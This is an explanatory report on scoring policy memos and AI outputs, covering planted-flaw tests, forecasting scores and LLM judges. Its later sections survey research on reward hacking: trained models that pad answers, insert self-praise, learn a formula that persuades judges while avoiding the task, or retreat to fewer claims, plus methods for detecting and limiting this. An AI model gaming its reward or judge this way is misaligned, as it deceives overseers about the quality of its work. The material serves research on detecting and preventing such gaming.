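An evaluator that is good at finding planted errors may be worse at finding the ones authors make by accident. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reviewing systems on both. The best system found more than 70% of the planted contradictions that concerned a paper's main claims. When it reviewed withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong, it identified the exact error in only 16% of them, or 26% if raising a similar concern counted.

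The gap arises partly because the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and theoretical physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning papers, and because some of the authors' explanations were too vague to match. But a reviewer could also notice some of the planted errors without understanding them, because they fitted awkwardly into the text. When people read 50 of them, they thought that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences.

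The same system came first on both tests, so planted flaws may still help a council choose between evaluators, even if they exaggerate how much the winner will catch. To estimate how much it will catch, the council would need old memos whose mistakes are now known. It would also need to know which mistakes are common. Litvak planted equal numbers of errors from each category and points out that the errors AI systems miss could be the most frequent or important ones in real papers.

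### How often researchers plant vagueness

These studies include close counterparts to the changed number and the reversed cause in the altered memos, but rarely to the lost detail. Researchers who test reviewers want errors that are objective and easy to locate, and a sentence that has become vague but is still true isn't exactly an error.

Mubric comes closest among the large collections, since 34 of its 201 operators omit something. But only 10 operators are meant to make an answer less insightful, and insight was not among the three most frequently targeted qualities in any of the test sets. No category is dedicated to making claims vaguer, although individual operators may do so. The three operators that delete information from a class diagram remove whole elements rather than make them vaguer.

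Several operators instead make claims stronger. Alharbi changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to a claim of beating them all, and Dycke and Gurevych removed the conditions from conditional findings. These are good tests for overclaiming, but a council that chose its evaluator by such tests alone could end up with one that marks down bold claims but not empty ones.

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) makes programming tasks vaguer with two operators, one that removes a single requirement and one that replaces words with less precise ones. A judge model confirms that each edit made only the intended change, and people check a sample. But the paper uses these edits to study how models write code from vague instructions, not to test an evaluator. The nearest evidence for prose comes from Xu and colleagues, whose judges scored noncommittal versions of essay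 reviews above the originals.

A tester could adapt these operators to memos and avoid most of the trouble with harmless flaws by weakening only claims that somebody has already confirmed. If the other city's published counts show an 11% fall, then "the charge affected car entries" follows from the original sentence, excludes much less and is no better supported. Two further edits would show why an evaluator's score had changed:

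| Original | Edited version | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The charge elsewhere cut car entries by 11% (confirmed) | The charge elsewhere affected car entries | Lower score |
| The charge elsewhere cut car entries by 11% (confirmed) | Car entries elsewhere fell by 11% because of the charge | Same score |
| This charge will cut car entries by at least 15% (unsupported) | This charge will probably cut car entries by about 11% | Higher score |

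An evaluator that checks only accuracy would miss the lost detail in the first row, and one that penalizes all hedging would get the last row wrong.

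## How much of an analysis can be scored by its predictions

A good judge might notice that "will probably cut car entries by about 11%" is better supported than "at least 15%". Only the traffic counts can show which forecast was closer. A council can use those counts to grade the memo, as long as it prepares before they arrive:

1. It finds each claim in the memo about the future.
2. It rewrites each one as a resolvable prediction, with a date and a criterion that will settle it.
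3. The analyst gives each prediction a probability.
4. Everyone waits.
5. The council scores the probabilities against what happened.

For example, "will cut traffic" might become "there is a 95% probability that the city's counters will record fewer weekday car entries in the first twelve months of the charge than in the twelve months before".

Experts have long avoided steps 2 and 3. In 1951 US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later found that colleagues who had approved the phrase took it to mean a probability anywhere from 20% to 80%. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for probabilities on questions with definite answers, because their published forecasts were usually too vague to grade. On average, the experts did no better than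 simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

Later tournaments use the same approach. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Subject experts did about as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. But the organisers wrote the questions, so nobody had to extract predictions from prose. Two readers of a memo or think-tank report may extract different predictions from the same paragraph.

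### What each claim can earn

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 if that probability was 100%, −0.69 if it was 50%, and −2.30 if it was 10%.

This is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains AI forecasters, gives the formal condition. A score S is strictly proper if, for every belief q and every report p,

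E[S(q, Y)] ≥ E[S(p, Y)]

where the outcome Y follows q, and the two sides are equal only if p = q. Suppose an analyst believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an average score of −0.61, while reporting 90% gives −0.76 and reporting 50% gives −0.69. If the score were simply the probability itself, reporting 70% would average 0.58 and reporting 100% would average 0.70, so exaggeration would pay.

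A good score doesn't show that a forecast was informative, because some events are easy to predict. The council should therefore subtract the score of a base-rate forecast, which uses only what it already knew:

gain = log(analyst's probability) − log(base-rate probability)

The council originally gave a fall of any size a probability of 90% and a fall of at least 15% a probability of 20%. With invented probabilities for the analyst, the memo's three claims can earn the following:

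| Claim | Base rate | Analyst | Gain if true | Gain if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can affect traffic" | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| "Will cut traffic" | 90% | 95% | +0.05 | −0.69 |
| "Will cut weekday car entries by at least 15%" | 20% | 80% | +1.39 | −1.39 |

The claim "can affect traffic" scores zero whatever happens. If car entries fall by 20%, the 15% claim scores more than twenty times as much as "will cut traffic", but the 15% claim scores −1.39 if entries fall by 11%.

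The 15% claim is still worth making if the analyst has good grounds for it. If 80% is the right probability, the claim scores 0.83 on average, which equals D, the earlier measure of how far a text moves its reader's expectations. More generally, *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that if two forecasters make the best use of what they know, the one with additional information will have the better expected score under a strictly proper rule. The score therefore rewards informativeness as well as accuracy.

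The gains from overlapping claims shouldn't be added together. An analyst could also predict falls of at least 14%, 13% and 12%. For each of the council's four possible results, these claims are either all true or all false, so the analyst would gain 1.39 four times for knowing one thing. The council can avoid this by asking for a single set of probabilities for the four results.

### Calibration and sharpness

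A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 60% probability happen 60% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Forecasts are sharper the closer they are to 0% or 100%. Suppose 100 cities introduce congestion charges and car entries fall by at least 15% in 20 of them. One analyst gives every city the base rate of 20%. Two others pick out the same 20 cities as more likely to see a fall that large, and it happens in 12 of those and 8 of the remaining 80.

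| Analyst | Promising cities | Other cities | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | −0.50 | 0 |
| Informed | 60% | 10% | −0.39 | +0.11 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 1% | −0.62 | −0.12 |

The first analyst is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a council tell one city from another. The overconfident analyst knows as much as the informed one, but would have scored better by reporting the base rate. *AlphaBet* says a forecaster has an information gap if it didn't find relevant evidence, and a reporting gap if its probabilities don't fit the evidence it found. The overconfident analyst has only a reporting gap, which is much easier to fix than an information gap.

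### Beating what the reader already had

How informative a forecast looks depends on the baseline. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first fifth of another model's training run and asked them to predict the rest. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. The best models scored 0.66 on smooth curves and 0.43 on noisy ones. Software that just extended the curve scored 0.62 and 0.13, so the best models' advantage over it was much larger on the noisy curves, even though their own scores were lower there.

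The same problem affects ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none reliably beat it. A forecaster that copies the price can therefore get an excellent score without telling a reader anything new. If the council's transport department has its own traffic forecast, that is a better baseline for the memo than the average of other cities.

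### Scoring the reader's forecast

A memo may give its readers good reasons to expect a fall in traffic without stating any probability. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) handles such cases by scoring the forecasts readers make after reading the text. It calls a model linguistically calibrated if the model's texts lead readers to make calibrated forecasts.

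To train such a model, they take a trivia question with a known answer and ask the model to write a paragraph on the topic. A reader then uses the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability. If x is the question, z the paragraph and y the correct answer, the model's reward is

log f(x, z)_y

where f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader gives to y. A smaller trained model plays the reader during training. For the tests, Band and colleagues used a larger language model and people, and told both to ignore what they already knew.

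Readers' forecasts were much better calibrated than, and at least as accurate as, those made with a version of the same model trained for factual accuracy. This also held for simulated readers on science questions unlike the trivia used in training.

A result from Band and colleagues shows why it matters who or what does the scoring. They also tested biographies by checking each claim separately. A version that had completed only the first stage of training was more accurate than the model trained for accuracy, partly because it wrote more claims that were true but less precise. Those claims would have been little help to a reader who had to forecast a specific date or job title.

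The council could ask its members for probabilities before and after they read the memo. If their probability of an 11% fall rises from 40% to 60%, and the fall occurs, the memo scores log(60 ÷ 40), or 0.41. The score reflects the memo's evidence and explanations as well as its explicit forecasts, but it also depends on how much the councillors trust the analyst.

If an analyst forecasts much better than readers of the analyst's memo do, the memo has probably omitted something useful. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, registered events that might result, and forecast the probability of each. Their average Brier score, the squared difference between probability and outcome, was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for the base rate (lower is better). But the same model did about as well when it saw only the registrations and the paper that had inspired them, so the agents' further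 reading gave them no measurable advantage.

Later methods keep parts of this idea. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) rewards a text for the share of prepared questions that a language model can answer from it, which measures how much the text conveys but does not account for confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models on short answers and adds a Brier score to the reward for being correct. This improved calibration, while ordinary training made it worse. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites answers with hedges that match the estimated chance of being right. That would make "probably" more meaningful but would not help with "can affect traffic", which is almost certainly true and needs no hedge.

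### Training on what happened next

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) scored a model's predictions against later events instead of the kind of answer key used for trivia questions. They collected news articles published up to a given date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The model gave a probability using only those articles. A separate model then used later news to determine what had happened, and the logarithmic score of the prediction served as the reward.

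That second model is still a judge, but its task is easier than judging the forecast. It is not given the forecast, and it has information that didn't exist when the forecaster answered. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions the model could not settle with high confidence.

Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, was trained on 5,120 questions and tested on later ones. Some test questions came from the same generator as the training questions, and others came from Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions.

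| Forecaster | Log score, Metaculus | Brier, Metaculus | Log score, generated | Brier, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | −0.693 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | −0.721 | 0.247 | −0.717 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | −0.683 | 0.211 | −0.714 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | −0.574 | 0.179 | −0.598 | 0.198 |

Training lowered the Brier score on the Metaculus questions by 27% and roughly halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size. However, the untrained model was a weak starting point, since it did worse than always answering 50% by the logarithmic score. Even 50% may be too easy a baseline. If a third of the questions resolved as "yes", always answering one in three would score −0.637, and the trained model's gain over the baseline would be 0.06 instead of 0.12.

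These questions resolved within days or weeks, but a council would wait much longer for feedback on a forecast for next year. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Milkyway, that looks for lessons before the outcome is known. It returns to the same open question several times and compares its notes to find factors it failed to track, evidence it should have checked and confidence it had no grounds for. It then adds short advice for its next attempt, and reviews that advice once the question resolves. Milkyway did well on two benchmarks of live questions, and controlled tests suggest that the advice helped beyond any gain from forecasting again.

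A council could ask its analyst to revise the forecast every three months. If the analyst lowers it after noticing a rail line that opened before the memo was written, the council learns of a flaw in the memo without waiting for the year's traffic counts. The revised forecast could still be wrong, but later forecasts tend to be more accurate. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), all 12 models improved between the early and late stages of an event when they could research it. Their average Brier score fell by about 10%, while the prediction market's fell by 27%.

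### Models and expert forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November.

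Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses superforecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck, though four of the professionals did better than every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

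Typical questions in these tournaments ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether a company will file for a stock market listing by March. The council needs a conditional forecast of how traffic will change *if* it adopts the charge. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but remained behind top superforecasters. Success on ordinary questions also may not carry over to unprecedented ones. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI did solve one, so that forecast has a logarithmic score of −3.0.

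### Matching next year's papers

A research proposal makes few explicit predictions, but one can ask whether other researchers later pursued the same idea. *TASTE* relied on the preferences of a few experts, whereas *IdeaTaste* uses the papers that a whole research community went on to publish. Language models wrote proposals in four areas of computer science from literature that ended in 2025. A judge model then compared them with papers from 2026 on five points: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Each point i has the weight

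wᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of human papers that have a match on that point among similar human papers. A shared research plan therefore counts for more than a shared motivation.

The human level, measured by how well the 2026 papers matched each other, was low, at 11% to 14% of the weighted points. The six models reached only 18% of that level. Proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than the papers' approaches and plans.

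An analysis can match what a community did and still be wrong. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers who didn't know who had written each text rated its proposals lowest, at 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. Each model's rating comes from only about 16 proposals, but the difference is large. Vagueness may explain part of it, because the weights depend on which point matches, so a generic problem scores as high as a specific one if the judge accepts the match.

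Matching does seem to provide some information. Reviewers rated the expected success of proposals with a human counterpart at 54 out of 100, compared with 47 for those without one. But the reviewers come from much the same community as the papers and may share its blind spots. If eight neighbouring cities introduce charges next year, a memo that recommended a charge will match their decisions even if traffic doesn't fall in any of them.

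Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, make a similar objection. A score based on a later paper rewards the one path that somebody happened to take, and in their example the better of two ideas changed when they chose a different later paper. Their benchmark, Lit2Test, instead gives a model four related papers and asks for a proposal with six parts:

- a gap in the literature;
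- a hypothesis;
- the smallest test that could decide it;
- the measurement that matters most;
- a result that would support the hypothesis;
- a result that would prove it wrong.

A judge model compared 1,200 pairs of proposals from four models and picked the same winner in both presentation orders for 950 of them. The resulting ranking was very stable, and a second judge model reproduced it. When Wang and colleagues clearly damaged the falsifying result in one proposal of a pair, the judge picked the undamaged proposal every time. But it rated the original proposals as differing in falsifiability in only 33 of 180 judgements, so the models differed mainly in the quality of their tests.

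Lit2Test checks whether a proposal could fail, not whether it would succeed. The council could require every memo to name a result that would prove it wrong, but a memo could comply by saying "we will have been wrong if traffic triples." The base rate shows that this is a weak test, because the council already thinks there is almost no chance of traffic tripling.

### How much of the memo is left

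Only some of the memo can become resolvable predictions, and the conversion often changes the meaning:

| Claim in the memo | Possible prediction | What the prediction leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The charge will cut traffic | Counters will record fewer weekday car entries than in the year before | What would have happened without the charge |
| The charge will pay for itself | The first audited accounts will show a surplus | Whether the surplus will last |
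| Residents will be healthier | Pollution at three named stations will fall by 5% within a year | Illnesses that take decades to develop |
| The charge is fair | Most residents will call it fair in a survey | Whether it is fair |
| The council should adopt the charge | None | Everything |

The council can score short-term substitutes for long-term effects, but these may mislead. For example, traffic could fall in the first year and return as drivers get used to paying. The council most needs help with the last two claims, and waiting would not settle either.

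If the council rejects the charge, it can't score any of the forecasts about what the charge would do. It could ask for forecasts both with and without the charge, but it could only score one of them. Suppose the analyst predicts that car entries will fall by 15% with the charge and stay the same without it. The council adopts the charge, and entries fall by exactly 15%. If the spread of remote work would have caused the same fall anyway, the analyst still gets an excellent score, even though the charge had no effect on car entries.

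Conditional forecasts can also reflect correlation rather than causation. Cities may tend to introduce charges when their traffic is already growing, so traffic could be higher in cities with charges even if every charge reduced it. Alexander describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to test causal forecasts in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position and change one decision. This works because the game, like a program being tested, can be run again.

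A good warning can score badly if people act on it and prevent what it predicted. Suppose the memo gives a 70% chance that drivers avoiding the centre will block the ring road, against a base rate of 20%. The council builds a bus lane in response, and the road stays clear. The analyst's gain over the base rate is log(30 ÷ 80), or −0.98, even though the warning may have been the most useful sentence in the memo. Adding "if the council does nothing" makes the forecast fairer, but it then can't be scored because the council acted.

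### Luck and easy questions

A forecast can also be right for bad reasons. Suppose an analyst relies on the false rule about cities with rivers and gives an 80% probability to large falls that have a 20% chance. The analyst has a 20% chance of beating the base rate after one forecast, but only about a 0.6% chance after ten independent forecasts. A city introduces its first charge only once, so scores are better evidence about an analyst or method with a long record than about a single memo.

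If a council has no such record and looks for signs of skill in the writing instead, polish is a poor guide. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the written reasons of the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters in its data and found that the better forecasters' text was harder to read.

Analysts can also choose what to predict. Measuring gain over a base rate removes the reward for obvious predictions, but an analyst could still score well on irrelevant ones, such as the colours of the payment signs. The council can prevent this by writing the questions before it commissions the memo.

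A prediction score should also count unanswered questions against the analyst. Metaculus ranks bots by total score instead of average score, which encourages answering more questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, one bot's average score would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 of 297 questions and finished 41st.

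## Whether the substitutes survive being trained against

Most of the evidence so far comes from text whose writers were not trying to raise the score. But developers can train a model by rewarding high scores, and an analyst whose fee depends on a score will soon learn what raises it. The model or the analyst may then raise the score without making the memos more informative. When a model does this in training, AI researchers call it *reward hacking*.

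### Why a good measure can stop working

Suppose a council's judge scores memos accurately, except that one draft in 1,000 happens to contain a phrase that earns full marks. If an analyst submits a single draft, this flaw almost never matters. If the analyst has a language model write 1,000 drafts and submits the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase. Selecting for the highest score therefore makes the flaw matter, even though the judge is still accurate on a typical draft.

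*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a case in which a scoring model ranked a wrong answer above 99.8% of the answers it scored. The answer was long and went through several steps of reasoning, as good answers often do.

Training makes this worse. The model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A phrase that appears by chance in a few high-scoring answers can therefore become common.

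To detect gaming, researchers also score the answers with a second measure that isn't used in training. If the training score keeps rising while this hidden score falls, the model is probably gaming the training score. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that this pattern could not arise just because the judge giving the hidden score is stricter, since a constant bias would lower all the hidden scores equally without changing their trend.

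### A hidden score that is exact

The hidden score is usually another model's opinion, but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task where software can compute it exactly. They trained a small language model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role, which have only 124,416 possible combinations, so software can identify which features decided each case. The exact score penalises an explanation for citing irrelevant features and omitting relevant ones.

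They then rewarded the model using a cruder check, which tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features can't lower the score on this check. By the end of training, the cruder score had reached 0.94, while the exact score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. The exact score fell in all ten repetitions, though by varying amounts.

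Another imperfect check rewarded the model just for stating the right decision, and the model learned almost nothing from it because nearly every answer passed. Random errors weakened the training without encouraging padding, and an LLM judge did no harm. The worst flaw was consistently over-rewarding something the model could easily produce.

### A hidden judge that was fooled too

Open-ended writing has no exact score, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the hidden judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, then trained writing models to get high scores from the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately.

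With judges that did not reason, most writing models eventually received scores close to 9 from the judge they trained with, but their scores from the hidden judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With judges that reasoned, both scores rose, which looked like real improvement.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the trained models, a version of the small Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same formula each time. The model avoided the task and added text that persuaded the judge its answer was good. The formula also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, which put it above Gemini 2.5. Changing the hidden judge's instructions to target the formula did not help. Two other starting models did not do as well on the benchmark,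 and newer judges might resist the formula. Still, the experiment shows that two rising curves don't prove the writing has improved.

Agreement on ordinary text, the usual test of a judge, would not have predicted these results. The largest judge without reasoning agreed with the hidden judge at 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a smaller judge that reasoned agreed at 0.86. Training against the non-reasoning judge lowered the hidden judge's scores, and training against the reasoning judge produced the formula that fooled the hidden judge. Rubrics written by the hidden judge raised the non-reasoning judge's agreement to 0.90, but the writing models still gamed it.

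### Unmet criteria and missing ones

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separately measures two ways rubrics can fail. The verifier, which is the model that applies the rubric, may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. For instance, if a council's rubric requires "a forecast of car entries and the evidence for it", the verifier might give credit for the forecast alone. The rubric may also omit something important, such as a penalty for padding.

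They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the criteria that the answers had newly gained credit for. The table gives the share of these that all three rejected and the change in overall quality, rated on a seven-point scale by judges who did not see the rubric.

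| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| New credits rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no trend |
| New credits rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no trend |
| Change in quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The stronger verifier removed much of the false credit, but quality still fell. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

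A better verifier can't fix this because it applies the same rubric. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A model could gain a lot by adding sentences and lose little if they were irrelevant. This imbalance fits the results, since the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't proved that the imbalance caused the fall in quality.

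The same distinction applies to every substitute for a trusted answer. A check has a weak *signal* if it is often wrong about what it examines, like a judge that can be persuaded by a confident tone. It has weak *coverage* if it leaves out things that matter. Suppose a memo correctly predicts an 11% fall in car entries but doesn't mention that the diverted traffic will block the ring road. A score for that forecast would be accurate, but the council would still be badly informed.

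### Rewarding different criteria at each step

A fixed rubric gives a model plenty of time to learn what satisfies it cheaply. A tidy summary, for example, might earn credit for "well organised" on every question. Rubric Dropout removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. With sₖ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion k, wₖ for that criterion's weight, and mₖ equal to 1 if the criterion stays in, the reward is

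R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ ÷ Σ mₖwₖ

All the answers to a question face the same criteria at any one step, so their scores remain comparable.

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions and tested them on different benchmarks. These are the hidden judge's scores, in percent, for the largest model:

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
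|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. In science, the hidden score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with about half the criteria removed. Removing 60% of the criteria made the late medical scores slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

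The table also suggests that stopping at the right time would have been a simpler remedy and helped more than dropout. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5, ten points above the best late average with dropout. To know when to stop, a developer needs a hidden score. The hidden judge in this study cost twenty times as much as the training judge, so Yang, Guo and colleagues used it only every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the panel.

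Dropout works less well when some criteria in a rubric overlap. If three criteria measure much the same thing and each is dropped half the time, all three are missing at once in only 12.5% of steps. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and this improved the hidden scores further. A method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers did worse than the ordinary rubric, with a late average of 27.0 in medicine. The model may have been learning to game those criteria.

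### Which flaws a model finds

A judge may have many flaws that a model never exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with CHERRL, a testbed in which they add the flaw themselves. One judge scores the answer normally, and another adds a bonus if the answer has a chosen feature:

training score = normal score + α × bonus

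The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α sets its weight. The features were particular words, a particular layout, good wishes and self-praise. Because the two parts are separate, the researchers can see when a model starts to get more of the bonus while doing worse on the task.

They tested each feature on health questions and on detailed instructions. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. It began as early as step 68, with good wishes in health answers, and as late as step 478, with self-praise on the instructions. It generally began later if the feature had first appeared mainly in poor answers. In the other two runs, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. It may have needed more training, so a judge that survives a short run could still fail in a longer one.

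The consequences were sometimes serious. Training without a bonus raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. An AI agent that could read the training logs, but not the separate scores, detected all six cases and estimated when they began with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three.

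Developers may be able to predict which flaw a model will exploit first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply how often the model produces a given flaw by how often the judge accepts it. If an empty phrase appears in 2% of drafts and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it earns a reward in 12 drafts per 1,000. A phrase that appears in 0.5% of drafts and is accepted 90% of the time earns a reward in only 4.5 per 1,000. This product identified the first flaw exploited in all 12 of the main runs where gaming occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6. However, the researchers first had to teach their small model the flawed answers, because it almost never produced them by itself.

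### How each substitute would be gamed

Training experiments have mostly tested LLM judges, rubrics and checks of factual claims. For the other substitutes, the likely forms of gaming are better supported by argument than by experiment:

| Substitute | Likely way to game it | Main weakness | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with a rubric | Padding and persuasion | Signal and coverage | Observed repeatedly |
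| Critics | Claims too vague or trivial to attack | Coverage, and signal if the judge is persuadable | Models retreat to fewer claims; vagueness only argued |
| Comparison with rival memos | Conventional phrases that the rivals also use | Coverage | Only argued |
| Planted flaws | Defects missing from the list | Coverage | Mostly argued |
| Forecasts | Safe or self-chosen questions | Coverage | One forecaster dropped its reasoning; choice of questions only argued |

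**Critics.** Rewarding an analyst for surviving criticism should encourage claims that are too vague to refute. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. They gave a model's answer 1 point if every claim in it had support and 0 otherwise, and deducted up to 0.2 if it contained little information. In one version, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 16.6 to 5.2, while the share that were correct rose from 28.7% to 52.2%. Part of the fall in claims occurred because the trained models declined about 30% of the biography questions.

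The deduction was probably too small. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of support, an answer with 16 claims has a 44% chance of containing no error. An answer with 5 claims has a 77% chance, so even after losing the full 0.2 it has the higher expected reward, at 0.57 against 0.44. But the model learned to make fewer claims, which is not quite the same as making vague ones. *RLAC* avoided much of this reduction by fixing the number of sentences, but did not test whether a model could fill them with claims that nobody could challenge.

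Critics can also game their own rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned rewards for covering the points in human critiques, so it wrote far too many critiques. After the researchers changed the reward to penalise this, longer training led it to repeat the same critique. Rewarding a council's reviewers for each objection could produce similar behaviour.

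**Comparison with rival memos.** Phrases used for every city don't raise a memo's score under the information measures, so an analyst would use phrases that depend on obvious facts, such as "the river crossings will limit diversion" for every city with a river. If the other analysts did the same, they would all score well without studying traffic.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) argues that scores of this type resist manipulation, but they can also miss useful information. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) uses the inequality

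I(Y₁; Y₂) ≤ I(X; Y₁)

where X is the task, Y₁ and Y₂ are two separate answers to it, and I is mutual information. Two analysts who work separately can't share more information than either has about the city, so their score is only a lower bound on what each of them learned. The tests of these measures, including those in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), which introduced GEM, edited finished texts instead of training a model to raise the score.

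**Planted flaws.** Suppose a developer improves an evaluator until it catches every flaw on a list, then trains a writing model against it. The training doesn't discourage flaws missing from the list, which rarely includes making a claim vaguer. Even without training, detection rates for planted flaws can mislead. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to questions about a database. Its model-based checks led it to withhold 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the AI had produced by itself. That is not much more than the share of correct control answers it withheld, which was between a third and two-fifths.

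A longer list of planted mistakes may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted mistakes in multiplication covered nearly all those the model made naturally, but training on them did not teach models to correct themselves.

Forecasts have the strongest signal of any substitute here because they are checked against outcomes that writing style can't affect, such as next year's traffic counts. Their weakness is that analysts who choose their own questions can avoid the hard ones. In the training experiments with forecasters, researchers supplied the questions, so the results don't show how much a model would avoid hard questions if it could choose its own.

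A model trained to forecast can keep its forecasts and drop its reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model rewarded for predicting which of two research ideas would do better. Late in training, it stopped writing out its reasoning and produced only the few words needed to state its choice. Its reward dropped briefly and then recovered. Its forecasts may have been as good as before, but a policy memo cut down in the same way would omit most of what a council needs to understand *why* one policy is better.

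### What the defences achieve

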